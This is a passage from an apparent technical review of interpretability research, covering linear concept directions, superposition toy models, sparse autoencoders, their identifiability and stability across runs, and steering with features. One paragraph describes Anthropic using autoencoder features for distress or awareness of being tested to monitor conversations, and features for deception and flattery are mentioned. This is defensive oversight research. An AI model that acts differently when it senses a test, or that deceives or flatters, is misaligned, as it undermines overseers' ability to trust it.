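The evidence on weekdays is still changing, and *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes that they lie on a circle. One of its tests uses 6,720 prompts that express different degrees of uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." These prompts help because the seven named days provide only seven points, which shapes other than a circle can also fit. On a ring, a gradual change from Monday to Thursday passes through the days between them, whereas if each day has its own spoke, Monday's can weaken as Thursday's strengthens.

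### Which linear hypothesis survives?

It is very unlikely that every concept has a single direction. Besides weekdays, Lee and colleagues list spirals for numbers and concentric shells for positions in a sequence. Relations between concepts are not all linear either. A linear map can often take a model's activations for a country to those for its capital, but this tends to fail for companies and their chief executives. Studies that Lee and colleagues cite found that linear relations are more common when the two names often appear together in the training data.

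The claim that some concepts have directions is well supported but almost impossible to refute, because any concept found to lack a direction can be counted as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend testing one concept at a time and stating the model, layer, dataset and permitted error, as well as whether the claim is that the concept can be read from the network or that the network uses it. The hypothesis has passed many such tests, including the Othello probes and the steering of gender in LLaMA-2.

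A broader version of the claim also remains tenable, in which a concept occupies a flat subspace that may have several dimensions. Yao and colleagues point out that a circle of weekdays fits this version, because the circle lies in a plane and an invertible linear map sends planes to planes. However, finding the subspace does not reveal how the concept varies inside it. The claim also becomes weaker as the subspace grows, since any set of activations fits into a subspace with enough dimensions.

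## How do sparse autoencoders look for concepts nobody has labelled?

Probes and differences in means can only find a concept that somebody has already thought of and labelled. One could look for others by checking what activates each neuron in a network, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In the image classifier Inception, one neuron responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

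Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They grew out of a hypothesis about why neurons are polysemantic.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. This causes interference, because one active concept looks like faint traces of others. If concepts are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, they seldom interfere with each other.

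Their toy model squeezes a list of concept values x into a shorter vector h and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction of one concept, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For three equally important and equally rare concepts in only two dimensions, the best directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When b = 0, the model gives these readings.

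| Active concepts | h | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active concept is recovered perfectly, because the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. Two active concepts are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel out.

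How well the triangle works depends on how often concepts occur together. Suppose each concept independently has the value 1 with probability p and is otherwise 0. The triangle's average squared error is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The model could instead give two concepts an axis each and always predict p for the third, with an average squared error of p(1 − p). The triangle has the lower error whenever p is below 1/3. At p = 0.05, its error is about 0.004, compared with 0.048 for separate axes. At p = 0.5, its error is 0.56, compared with 0.25 for separate axes.

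Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained such models. If concepts were usually active, a model represented only the most important ones, one per dimension, much like principal component analysis. When concepts were active less often, the model represented more of them, arranged in opposite pairs, triangles or pentagons. This never helped a model without the ReLU. Another toy network learned to compute the absolute values of more than 40 numbers with only 40 neurons, so superposition can support calculation as well as storage.

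These experiments prove that superposition can happen, but the researchers thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons do not prove that superposition is present either. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word. If the neuron responds to one context, the model predicts that context's next word perfectly but has to guess among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it responds to two contexts, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours a polysemantic neuron even without superposition. Some interpretability researchers now dispute that ordinary networks need untangling, but superposition was the working assumption behind SAEs.

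### Sparse coding

If a layer holds concepts in superposition, someone who sees only its activations has to work out both the directions and which of them are active. Neuroscientists had already studied this problem under the name sparse coding. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) described an image as a weighted sum of patterns, with most of the weights at or near zero. Patterns learned from natural images in this way resembled the small, oriented ones that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. Olshausen and Field were particularly interested in overcomplete codes, which have more patterns than the input has dimensions.

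An overcomplete code can describe the same input in many ways. The three directions of the triangle add up to zero, so the vector (1, 0) could represent the concept values 1, 0 and 0, or 2, 1 and 1, or in general 1 + t, t and t. If no value can be negative, the sum 1 + 3t is smallest when t = 0, which gives the true values. Minimizing the sum in this way also recovers 1, 1 and 0 when two concepts are active.

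Researchers had applied sparse coding to word vectors long before SAEs. Klindt and colleagues describe 2015 work in which people had to pick out the word that did not belong in a group. People were right 57% of the time with groups drawn from the original coordinates and 71% of the time with groups drawn from sparse ones.

Bricken and colleagues tried several classic sparse-coding algorithms but chose an autoencoder, partly because it could handle billions of examples. They also worried that the classic algorithms were too strong and might recover concepts that the network could not use. In the triangle, for example, when two concepts are active, sparse coding recovers them at full strength, while the toy model's own readout recovers them at only half strength.

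### One step of training

In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an SAE computes

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e) and x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

Here x is an activation vector from the network under study. The encoder turns it into a longer list of numbers f, and the decoder rebuilds x from that list. Researchers call the entries of f features. Each column of the decoder matrix W_d is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

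‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The squared distance is the reconstruction loss. The sum is a sparsity penalty, also called an L1 penalty. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. The SAE could lower the penalty without using fewer features by making every fᵢ tiny and every direction very long, so Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of each direction at 1.

For example, suppose x = (1, 0), λ = 0.1, all the biases are zero, and only one feature responds. Its encoder weights and decoder direction are both (0.8, 0.6).

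1. The encoder computes f = 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8.
2. The decoder computes x̂ = 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.64, 0.48).
3. The error is (0.36, −0.48), so the reconstruction loss is 0.36. The penalty adds 0.08, for a total of 0.44.
4. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves the decoder direction to about (0.86, 0.52), and rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.85, 0.52). The direction has turned from 37 degrees away from x to 31.
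5. The encoder changes much less. 0.8 is already the best amount of the old direction, so only the penalty has any effect, and it lowers f slightly.

Features that did not respond to x do not change, because the slope of ReLU is zero for them. A feature that never responds to anything therefore never improves, and researchers call it dead. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead features to point towards activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. They trained the SAE on about 8 billion activation vectors, in a million steps of 8,192 vectors each.

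A sparse autoencoder finds features without using labels. A person or a language model names a feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also describes methods that start from the words a feature makes the model more likely to produce.

### TopK and JumpReLU

The L1 penalty is meant to switch off unnecessary features, but it also weakens the necessary ones, an effect called shrinkage. If a feature's true strength is a, the value of f that minimises (a − f)² + λf is a − λ/2. With a = 2 and λ = 0.4, f is 1.8.

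Later designs choose the active features in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. If the encoder computes 2.0, 0.9 and 0.3 for one word and 2.0, 0.4 and 0.3 for another, ordinary ReLU keeps all six values. TopK with k = 2 keeps two for each word, while JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 keeps two for the first word and one for the second. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch, so it can also keep more features for some words than for others. Gated SAEs use separate calculations to determine whether a feature is active and how strong it is.

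It is still unclear which sparse autoencoder design is best, even though some reconstruct activations better than others. According to Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK. Comparisons of BatchTopK with JumpReLU are mixed when they measure how much a language model's predictions worsen after its activations are replaced with the reconstructions. The survey also cites an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. In a language model, the right k is hard to choose because nobody knows how many concepts are active at once.

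### The results that established the method

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, studied two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. GPT-4 described each feature from texts that activated it, and a language model then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other texts. Each feature's interpretability score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. On average, SAE features scored far higher than neurons, random directions, or directions from principal component analysis or ICA. The advantage faded in later layers. SAEs did no better than ICA in layer 4 and barely better than the alternatives in the last layer.

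Scores varied widely around the average. The first five features in one dictionary, whose order was arbitrary, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The feature that scored 0.55 responded to the letter W, and the one that scored −0.11 had the vague description "actions performed by a subject or object". Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether features affected the model's output. Removing a feature for apostrophes mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next, as expected from words like "let's".

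Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and split that layer's activations into 4,096 features. One of the researchers rated features and neurons on a 14-point scale without knowing which was which. The rater saw samples from the whole range of activation strengths, whereas the earlier SoLU ratings had relied on the strongest activations. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the rater could not even guess what the neuron represented. These scores come from only one rater and 162 features and neurons.

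Their most detailed example is a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training data, but 81% of the text where the feature was active and 98% where it was strongly active. No single neuron corresponded to the feature. Setting it to its maximum made the model more likely to write in Arabic script, although the SAE was not trained on the model's output. They also trained an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, and could make little sense of its features except those for single words. This suggests that the richer features in the original model reflect what it had learned and not just patterns in the text.

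The 4,096 features did not account for everything the layer did. When the researchers replaced its activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's predictions lost 21% of the benefit the layer provides. An SAE with 131,072 features reduced this to 5.5%.

It was still unclear whether the method would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features were dead, leaving roughly 12 million in use.

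Many features were surprisingly abstract. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, even though the SAE was trained only on text. Others responded to security flaws in code, to deception and to flattery. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into these features, since a model can represent lying without being inclined to lie.

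### How an SAE differs from a β-VAE

Like a β-VAE, a sparse autoencoder learns without labels by reconstructing its input under a penalty on the code. The two methods otherwise work in almost opposite ways.

| | β-VAE | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Raw data, such as images | Activations of a trained network |
| Length of the code | Much shorter than the input (ten numbers in the 12,000-model study) | Usually longer than the input (up to 34 million numbers for Claude 3 Sonnet) |
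| Penalty | Distance from a prior with independent coordinates | Sum of the feature values, or a limit on how many are active |
| Typical code | Every useful coordinate varies across most inputs | Nearly every feature is zero |

The difference in length reflects different assumptions about which concepts there are to find. A disc always has a position and a size, so a β-VAE can reasonably give each property a permanent coordinate. Arabic script is absent from almost all text, and a code of ten numbers has little room for it. Elhage and colleagues suggested that disentangling may have been difficult because data depend on many rare factors that matter little individually but a lot together. A VAE's bell-curve prior might even encourage superposition, since the sum of sparse variables looks more like a bell curve as more of them are added.

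Rotation also affects the two penalties differently. A β-VAE's prior is the same after any rotation, so only the encoder's noise favours particular axes. The L1 penalty does so directly. Rotating the code (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which raises the penalty from 1 to 1.41. Sparsity is therefore the SAE's main inductive bias, and it helps only if the concepts are sparse.

The training loss of a VAE or an SAE doesn't show whether what it has learned is meaningful. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would identify good SAEs, much as disentanglement researchers had looked for a way to choose good VAEs without labels. They found none that was satisfactory and relied on several measures, including inspecting the features themselves.

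### SAEs in 2026

By 2026, researchers were using SAEs for more than cataloguing concepts. In a survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues describe applications in classification, document search, speech and control of a model's output. One system improves search across languages by removing features that identify a text's language, so that documents match by meaning. According to the survey, the benefit over simpler methods depends on the task. Newer designs arrange features in nested levels of detail, group them into curved surfaces, or encourage them to change smoothly over a text. These designs are partly a response to known faults such as absorption, where a broad feature fails to activate in some cases because a more specialised one activates instead.

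Anthropic uses SAEs to investigate worrying behaviour in its own models. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes looking for features that are active in a troubling conversation, such as those for distress or awareness of being tested, and using them to monitor other conversations. The main difficulty is that an ordinary SAE gives a separate list of features for every token, so even a short conversation can produce thousands of activations, many of them about grammar or particular words.

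Researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme therefore tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of a conversation before training the SAE. In one example, a chatbot wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it was 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the averaged version's strongest feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the averaged features to be the better complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But they were worse for identifying a particular turn among ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for the ordinary features, because averaging loses the exact words.

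Superposition also makes it harder to explain how features work together. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that it can create connections between features that are only side effects of sharing dimensions. This was their main reason for studying attribution graphs, which trace how features produce one particular output, before trying to describe the whole model.

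## Does untangling after training escape the impossibility result?

The theorem of Locatello and colleagues covers methods that use only unlabelled data and assume almost nothing about the function that generated it, so it does not apply to a probe trained with labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses no labels, and it avoids the theorem only by assuming that concepts are sparse and that activations are a linear mixture of them. These assumptions are inductive biases, like the VAE's assumption of independence, and they suit some concepts better than others.

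### Labels settle the matter for probes

A probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, which can measure any direction in them. Labels determine which direction corresponds to a disc's size. The probe can therefore read size from the mixed code, even though neither coordinate corresponds to size alone.

If the network instead encodes size along a spiral, no weighted sum of its activations will predict the labels of new pictures, so the failure will be obvious. A method that doesn't use labels has no comparable way to detect the failure.

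### What sparsity adds

Ordinary training has already removed some of the ambiguity. Roeder and colleagues showed that networks making the same predictions differ at their last layer only by an invertible linear map, provided their outputs are diverse enough. That still leaves infinitely many possible sets of axes. An SAE uses sparsity to choose among them.

If an input contains only one of two concepts with perpendicular directions, rotating its code from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) raises the L1 penalty from 1 to 1.41, so the penalty favours the original axes.

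The penalty's preference can reverse when concepts appear together. An input that contains both has the code (1, 1), which sums to 2, but its code on the rotated axes is (1.41, 0), which sums to 1.41. If a fraction q of inputs contain both concepts and the rest contain exactly one, the average sum is 1 + q on the original axes and 1.41 on the rotated ones. The penalty is therefore lower on the axes that mix the concepts when q is above 0.41. If both concepts instead follow independent bell curves of the same width, every rotation has the same average sum, so the penalty cannot identify the original axes.

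### When is a sparse code unique?

This question is central to dictionary learning, which looks for directions that describe data sparsely, and to compressed sensing, which recovers sparse signals from few measurements. Suppose we already know the dictionary D, whose columns are the concept directions, and at most k concepts are active at once. If two codes z and z′ reproduce the same activation, then

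D(z − z′) = 0,

and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. The code is therefore unique if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent.

For example, suppose a dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). Any two of these are linearly independent, so a code with one active concept is unique. But if up to two concepts may be active, the activation (1, 1) could be either one unit each of (1, 0) and (0, 1), or about 1.41 units of (0.71, 0.71).

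Noise calls for a stronger condition. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, require a constant γ > 0 such that

‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every vector v with at most 2k nonzero entries. If two activations differ by 0.1, their codes then differ by at most 0.1/γ. This is the lower half of the restricted isometry property, which also limits how much D can stretch a sparse vector. Random directions can meet the condition with high probability even when they greatly outnumber the dimensions.

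An SAE also has to learn D, which requires much richer data. According to Peng and colleagues, earlier work proved that the dictionary is unique, up to order, if the data are rich enough. Their version requires every possible combination of k concepts to occur, with sufficiently varied strengths. They proved that any smaller dictionary meeting the same condition on D must then use at least twice as many directions for some inputs. But real text cannot be this varied, because even 1,000 concepts with five active at a time give over eight trillion combinations.

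Some concepts may also always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no unsupervised method based on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For instance, if thunder and lightning appeared in exactly the same texts and with the same strength, the activations would contain only the sum of their directions.

### When one concept implies another

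Often one concept implies another, but not the reverse. The word "lion" starts with L, but most words that start with L are not "lion". Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use this example to illustrate absorption, in which a specific feature stops a general one from activating.

Suppose "starts with L" has the direction (1, 0) and "lion" has the direction (0, 1). An SAE with two features could describe the words in either of these ways.

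| Word | Activation | Separate features | With absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| lemon | (1, 0) | L = 1 | L = 1 |
| lion | (1, 1) | L = 1, lion = 1 | lion = 1.41 |

With absorption, the "lion" feature has the direction (0.71, 0.71), so it also encodes that the word starts with L. Both versions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but absorption needs only one active feature for "lion" instead of two and lowers the sum from 2 to 1.41. Sparsity therefore favours the version in which the L feature is inactive for "lion". Anyone who used that feature to find words starting with L would miss "lion", and the reconstruction error would not reveal the problem.

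Peng and colleagues discuss an identity that shows how much freedom there is. Let p be the direction of a general concept and c that of a specific one, with strengths s and t. For any number λ,

s p + t c = (s + λt) p + t (c − λp).

In the example, s = t = 1 for "lion", and λ = −1 gives the version with absorption, apart from rescaling the new direction to length 1. However, λ = −1 fails if the specific concept is sometimes stronger than the general one. With s = 1 and t = 2, the general feature's strength would be −1, which most SAEs do not allow. If t can be arbitrarily large compared with s, λ cannot be negative, and the general feature stays active on every input that contains the general concept.

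Feature splitting is a related problem, in which a larger SAE replaces a smaller SAE's general feature with several specific ones. For example, an SAE with only one feature for the concepts "pet", "dog" and "cat" will learn roughly "pet". With two features, it does best with "pet dog" and "pet cat", so no feature is active for all pets. With three, it can represent all the concepts if the sparsity limit lets "pet" and "dog" be active together.

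Peng and colleagues observed this sequence in SAEs trained on an embedding model, a network that turns a whole text into a single vector. The table shows how often the feature for "starts with a" was active on items with each of four beginnings.

| Features in the SAE | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

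The general feature partly disappeared in the medium-sized SAE and returned in the largest one. But the largest SAE could have 128 features active at once, compared with 32 for the two smaller ones. When the researchers let the smaller SAEs use 128 as well, the partial loss in the medium-sized SAE went away. Too strict a limit on active features may therefore be the main cause of splitting.

### What each architecture takes for granted

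Sparsity is only part of an SAE's bias. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed that how an SAE switches its features on and off also determines which concepts it can isolate. They compared this to Locatello and colleagues' conclusion, because in both cases a method's biases have to match the structure of the data.

| SAE | Concepts it can isolate | Number of active features |
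|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | Those that a flat boundary separates from all others | Can differ between concepts |
| TopK | Those that differ from others in angle | The same for every concept |

A flat boundary can be a problem when one concept lies between two others. If mild, moderate and strong heat lie at 1, 2 and 3 along one direction, a ReLU feature can isolate strong heat but not moderate heat, because it is active only on one side of a threshold.

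Hindupur and colleagues tested this with artificial clusters of points in two dimensions. They used the F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but at most 0.5 on one that it could not. In a test with five concepts that occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a concept's variance only if k was larger than the concept's number of dimensions.

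Their own design, SpaDE, turns features on according to how close an activation is to certain learned points. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster, but it assumes that concepts are separated by distance, and it can split one concept into several pieces. Bhalla and colleagues similarly distinguish methods that treat concepts as directions from those that treat them as points. If an SAE has no feature for a concept, the network may still represent that concept in a form that this type of SAE cannot isolate.

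### Do different runs find the same features?

If sparsity identified the concepts, SAEs trained from different random seeds should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and decoder direction both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

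Two SAEs with 131,072 features, trained on Llama 3 8B from different random seeds, shared only 30% of their features. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, SAEs with 32,768 features shared 42%, and about 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any of eight other runs. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK ones. Many of the unmatched features had clear explanations, so one run can lack interpretable features that appear in another.

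Paulo and Belrose attributed the differences to the many local optima of the training loss. Uniqueness theorems usually describe the best solution, or one close to it, so training can still stop at a solution they don't cover. Kumar and Poole had suggested much the same explanation for the differences between runs of a VAE.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement between runs. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2, and a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Their dictionaries were smaller than Paulo and Belrose's, and they compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test.

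The unstable features were also less important. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. Automatically generated explanations of the unstable features more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they spanned similar subspaces in every run. The runs therefore differed mainly in the axes within those subspaces, which is the original problem of disentanglement on a smaller scale. Concepts with several dimensions could produce this pattern. For example, if weekdays lie on a circle, many different sets of directions describe the circle's plane equally well.

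More data can make SAE features more reproducible, but only up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Yet training on 5 million tokens was enough to reconstruct the activations nearly as well as the full SAE did, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features are reproducible. They also proved that, with enough data, the features converge if training succeeds and all the best solutions contain the same features, but more data cannot make that second condition true.

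### Are features the basic units?

Features also vary with the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether SAEs can provide a unique and complete list of indivisible features. The researchers trained one SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of another. The meta-SAE often split a feature into a combination of features found in a smaller SAE. They also combined features from SAEs of different sizes and concluded that the dictionaries were incomplete. They suggested choosing the size to suit the task.

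Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. In their account, a medium-sized SAE learns compounds such as "pet dog" and "pet cat", which a meta-SAE could split because they share the direction for "pet". A large enough SAE with the right sparsity should learn the parts separately, starting with the most common concepts.

Their results partly support this. Around 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in all five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, whereas directions from principal component analysis mostly had no match. The median cosine similarity between directions for related beginnings, such as "ap" and "ad", also fell from 0.144 with 32,768 features to 0.008 with 131,072, although the larger SAE again had a looser limit on sparsity.

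These results may be compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose, who found less overlap in larger SAEs, because a larger SAE can keep the common features of a small one while adding many rare features that differ between runs. Peng and colleagues tested only the final outputs of two embedding models, so the inner layers of language models remain to be tested.

### A stable answer can still be wrong

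Stability matters because people want to use the features. Squires and Ravikumar note that if two runs give different features for what looks like the same concept, the same edit to that concept will change the network's activations in different ways. But several runs can also give the same wrong answer. In the example of words starting with L, the version with absorption has the lower penalty, so every run might produce it. Principal component analysis always gives the same directions on the same data, apart from their signs, but those directions often mix several concepts.

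A clear explanation is not proof either. Gerasimov and colleagues cite 2025 work by Heap and colleagues, who trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and still got plausible automatic explanations. One likely reason is that even a random network gives different words different vectors, so an SAE can find features for particular words although the network has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found mostly single-word features when they shuffled a model's weights. A fair test of an SAE should therefore check whether the trained network yields features that a random one does not.

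Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model. Researchers can measure stability on any network, but they need artificial data or labelled concepts to check whether features are correct.

### Learning from differences

Sparse shift autoencoders, which Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2025, learn from the differences between pairs of activations. If x = Dz and x′ = Dz′, then

x′ − x = D(z′ − z),

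so any concept that stays the same cancels out. The method assumes that only a few concepts change within each pair.

This can reverse the preference for absorption. The difference between "lion" and "lemon" is (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1). With separate features, only the "lion" feature changes. With absorption, the SAE must add 1.41 units of the "lion" feature and subtract one unit of L, so the correct, separate features are now sparser. For "lion" and "tiger", however, the difference is (1, 1), which again favours absorption. The method therefore depends on which concepts happen to change, a weakness it shares with the paired images used to train Ada-GVAE. In tests by Mueller and colleagues, it handled correlated concepts well but did not recover them perfectly.

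### Making SAEs more stable

Locatello returned to the problem in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026). The paper points out that a stable dictionary is not enough, because the codes can still vary. For instance, two encoders could share a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), but one could represent (1, 1) as the sum of the first two directions and the other as about 1.41 times the third. The paper proves that for some dictionaries, a different and equally accurate encoder always exists.

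They then proved that both the dictionary and the codes are nearly unique if reconstruction is accurate, concepts occur in sufficiently varied combinations, and the restricted isometry property approximately holds for the combinations that actually occur. That last condition is much easier to check than one covering every possible combination.

They made three cumulative changes to a TopK SAE. The table shows the overlap between two runs' active features, measured as the number active in both divided by the number active in either.

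| Version | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Features may be negative | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Penalty on overlapping directions | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Encoder with five steps | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The complete method was almost perfectly stable on artificial data, but on real activations it was less stable than an ordinary TopK SAE, even though it reconstructed them better. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training the method. Allowing negative features helped on Pythia-160M, probably because a concept and its opposite no longer needed separate directions. Even in the best result on real activations, a large share of the active features differed between runs.

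### Changing where sparsity applies

Concept Component Analysis keeps the sparsity assumption but applies it to a different quantity. It builds on Liu and colleagues' result that a language model's representation is approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of concepts. Zero means that a feature is absent in an ordinary SAE, but a log-probability of zero means that the concept is certainly present, because log 1 = 0. The method therefore applies the sparsity penalty after a roughly exponential function, which turns log-probabilities back into something like probabilities.

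Liu and colleagues tested the method on 27 concepts for which they had pairs of words differing only in that concept. Its features correlated at roughly 0.7 to 0.8 with estimates from labelled data, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for SAEs. This is evidence that the features are correct, not just stable, at least for those concepts. On 113 classification tasks with few examples, its advantage over SAEs was not statistically significant.

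### Back to independent component analysis

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) went back to linear ICA, a method decades older than SAEs that explicitly searches for non-Gaussian directions. Non-Gaussianity is closely related to sparsity. If a concept is active a fraction p of the time, with values 1 and −1 equally likely, and is 0 otherwise, its excess kurtosis is 1/p − 3. For a concept active 1% of the time, this is 97, compared with 0 for a Gaussian variable. Liu and Han found that the directions of published SAEs are much less Gaussian than random ones, although SAEs are not trained for this.

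1. Rescale every activation vector to length 1, so that a few very large ones do not dominate.
2. Centre and whiten the activations, which makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1.
3. Find the rotation that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible.

Cunningham and colleagues found ICA directions harder to interpret than SAE features on average, but Liu and Han argue that earlier comparisons used ICA software that works badly on language models. They changed the algorithm to run on graphics processors and to accept a result once 95% of the components had converged. ICA doesn't require training a separate neural network, which saves a great deal of computation. They say that training Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3.

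To see whether the results were interpretable, annotators examined 150 randomly chosen components from three small language models. They labelled 127 with high confidence. A second expert then wrote sentences that should activate each component and similar ones that should not. This check supported 121 labels fully and the other six partly. One component, labelled "gaming language", responded strongly to advice about fighting a dragon but barely to a sentence with the same structure about leaving before dinner.

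ICA and SAEs find directions that only partly match. On the project page for *ICA Lens*, a GPT-2 component for conditional repetition has a cosine similarity of 0.75 with its closest SAE feature, but many other components match only moderately or weakly. Liu and Han therefore recommend ICA as a quick first look that complements SAEs.

ICA also cannot return more components than the activations have dimensions, a limit that SAEs were designed to avoid. Its classical uniqueness theorem assumes that the sources are independent and do not outnumber the dimensions. If a layer holds more concepts than dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, the theorem does not apply, and ICA has to leave some concepts out or blend them together.

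## Do the recovered directions separate concepts when they are used?

A feature that responds to only one concept may still change several concepts when someone amplifies it. For example, amplifying a feature to make a model's text more positive may also change the text's subject. Mueller and colleagues tested what sparse autoencoder (SAE) features respond to and what the same features change when amplified, and found that most responded to one concept but changed many.

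### Disentanglement scores for language models

For both tests, Mueller and colleagues used the labelled sentences described earlier. These came from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that builds each sentence by choosing at random among permitted words and phrases. Voice (active or passive) and tense (past or present) had two values each, sentiment had three (positive, neutral or negative), and domain had four (news, science, fantasy or other).

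The two language models were Pythia-70M and the much larger Gemma-2-2B. Besides linear probes, the comparison included ReLU, TopK, SpaDE and sparse shift autoencoders.

Their basic measure takes the feature that correlates most strongly with each concept and averages these correlations. Probes usually scored much higher than SAEs on this measure, and they stayed ahead until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached 0.9. Publicly available SAEs, trained on a far larger amount of ordinary text, did about as well as the best SAEs trained on the artificial sentences, so a lack of specialised data does not seem to have held SAEs back.

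The DCI scores point to a different cause, low completeness. Each concept was spread over many features, although all the SAEs scored high on the other measures. Most features were specific to one concept (disentanglement), and simple classifiers could recover the concepts from the features (informativeness and explicitness). But a probe restricted to a few features generally needed about ten before its accuracy stopped improving. This spreading is a case of the feature splitting described in the previous section.

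These scores suggest that steering a single feature might have too little effect on its concept but should not affect other concepts. Mueller and colleagues predicted this themselves.

### Steering one feature moved other concepts

For each concept value, such as positive sentiment, they took the feature that correlated with it best and set it to five times its highest activation in training. They then used probes on the model's last layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept value changed, and summarised the changes with two ratios.

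- Selectivity is the change that a feature causes in its own concept, divided by the sum of the changes it causes in other concepts.
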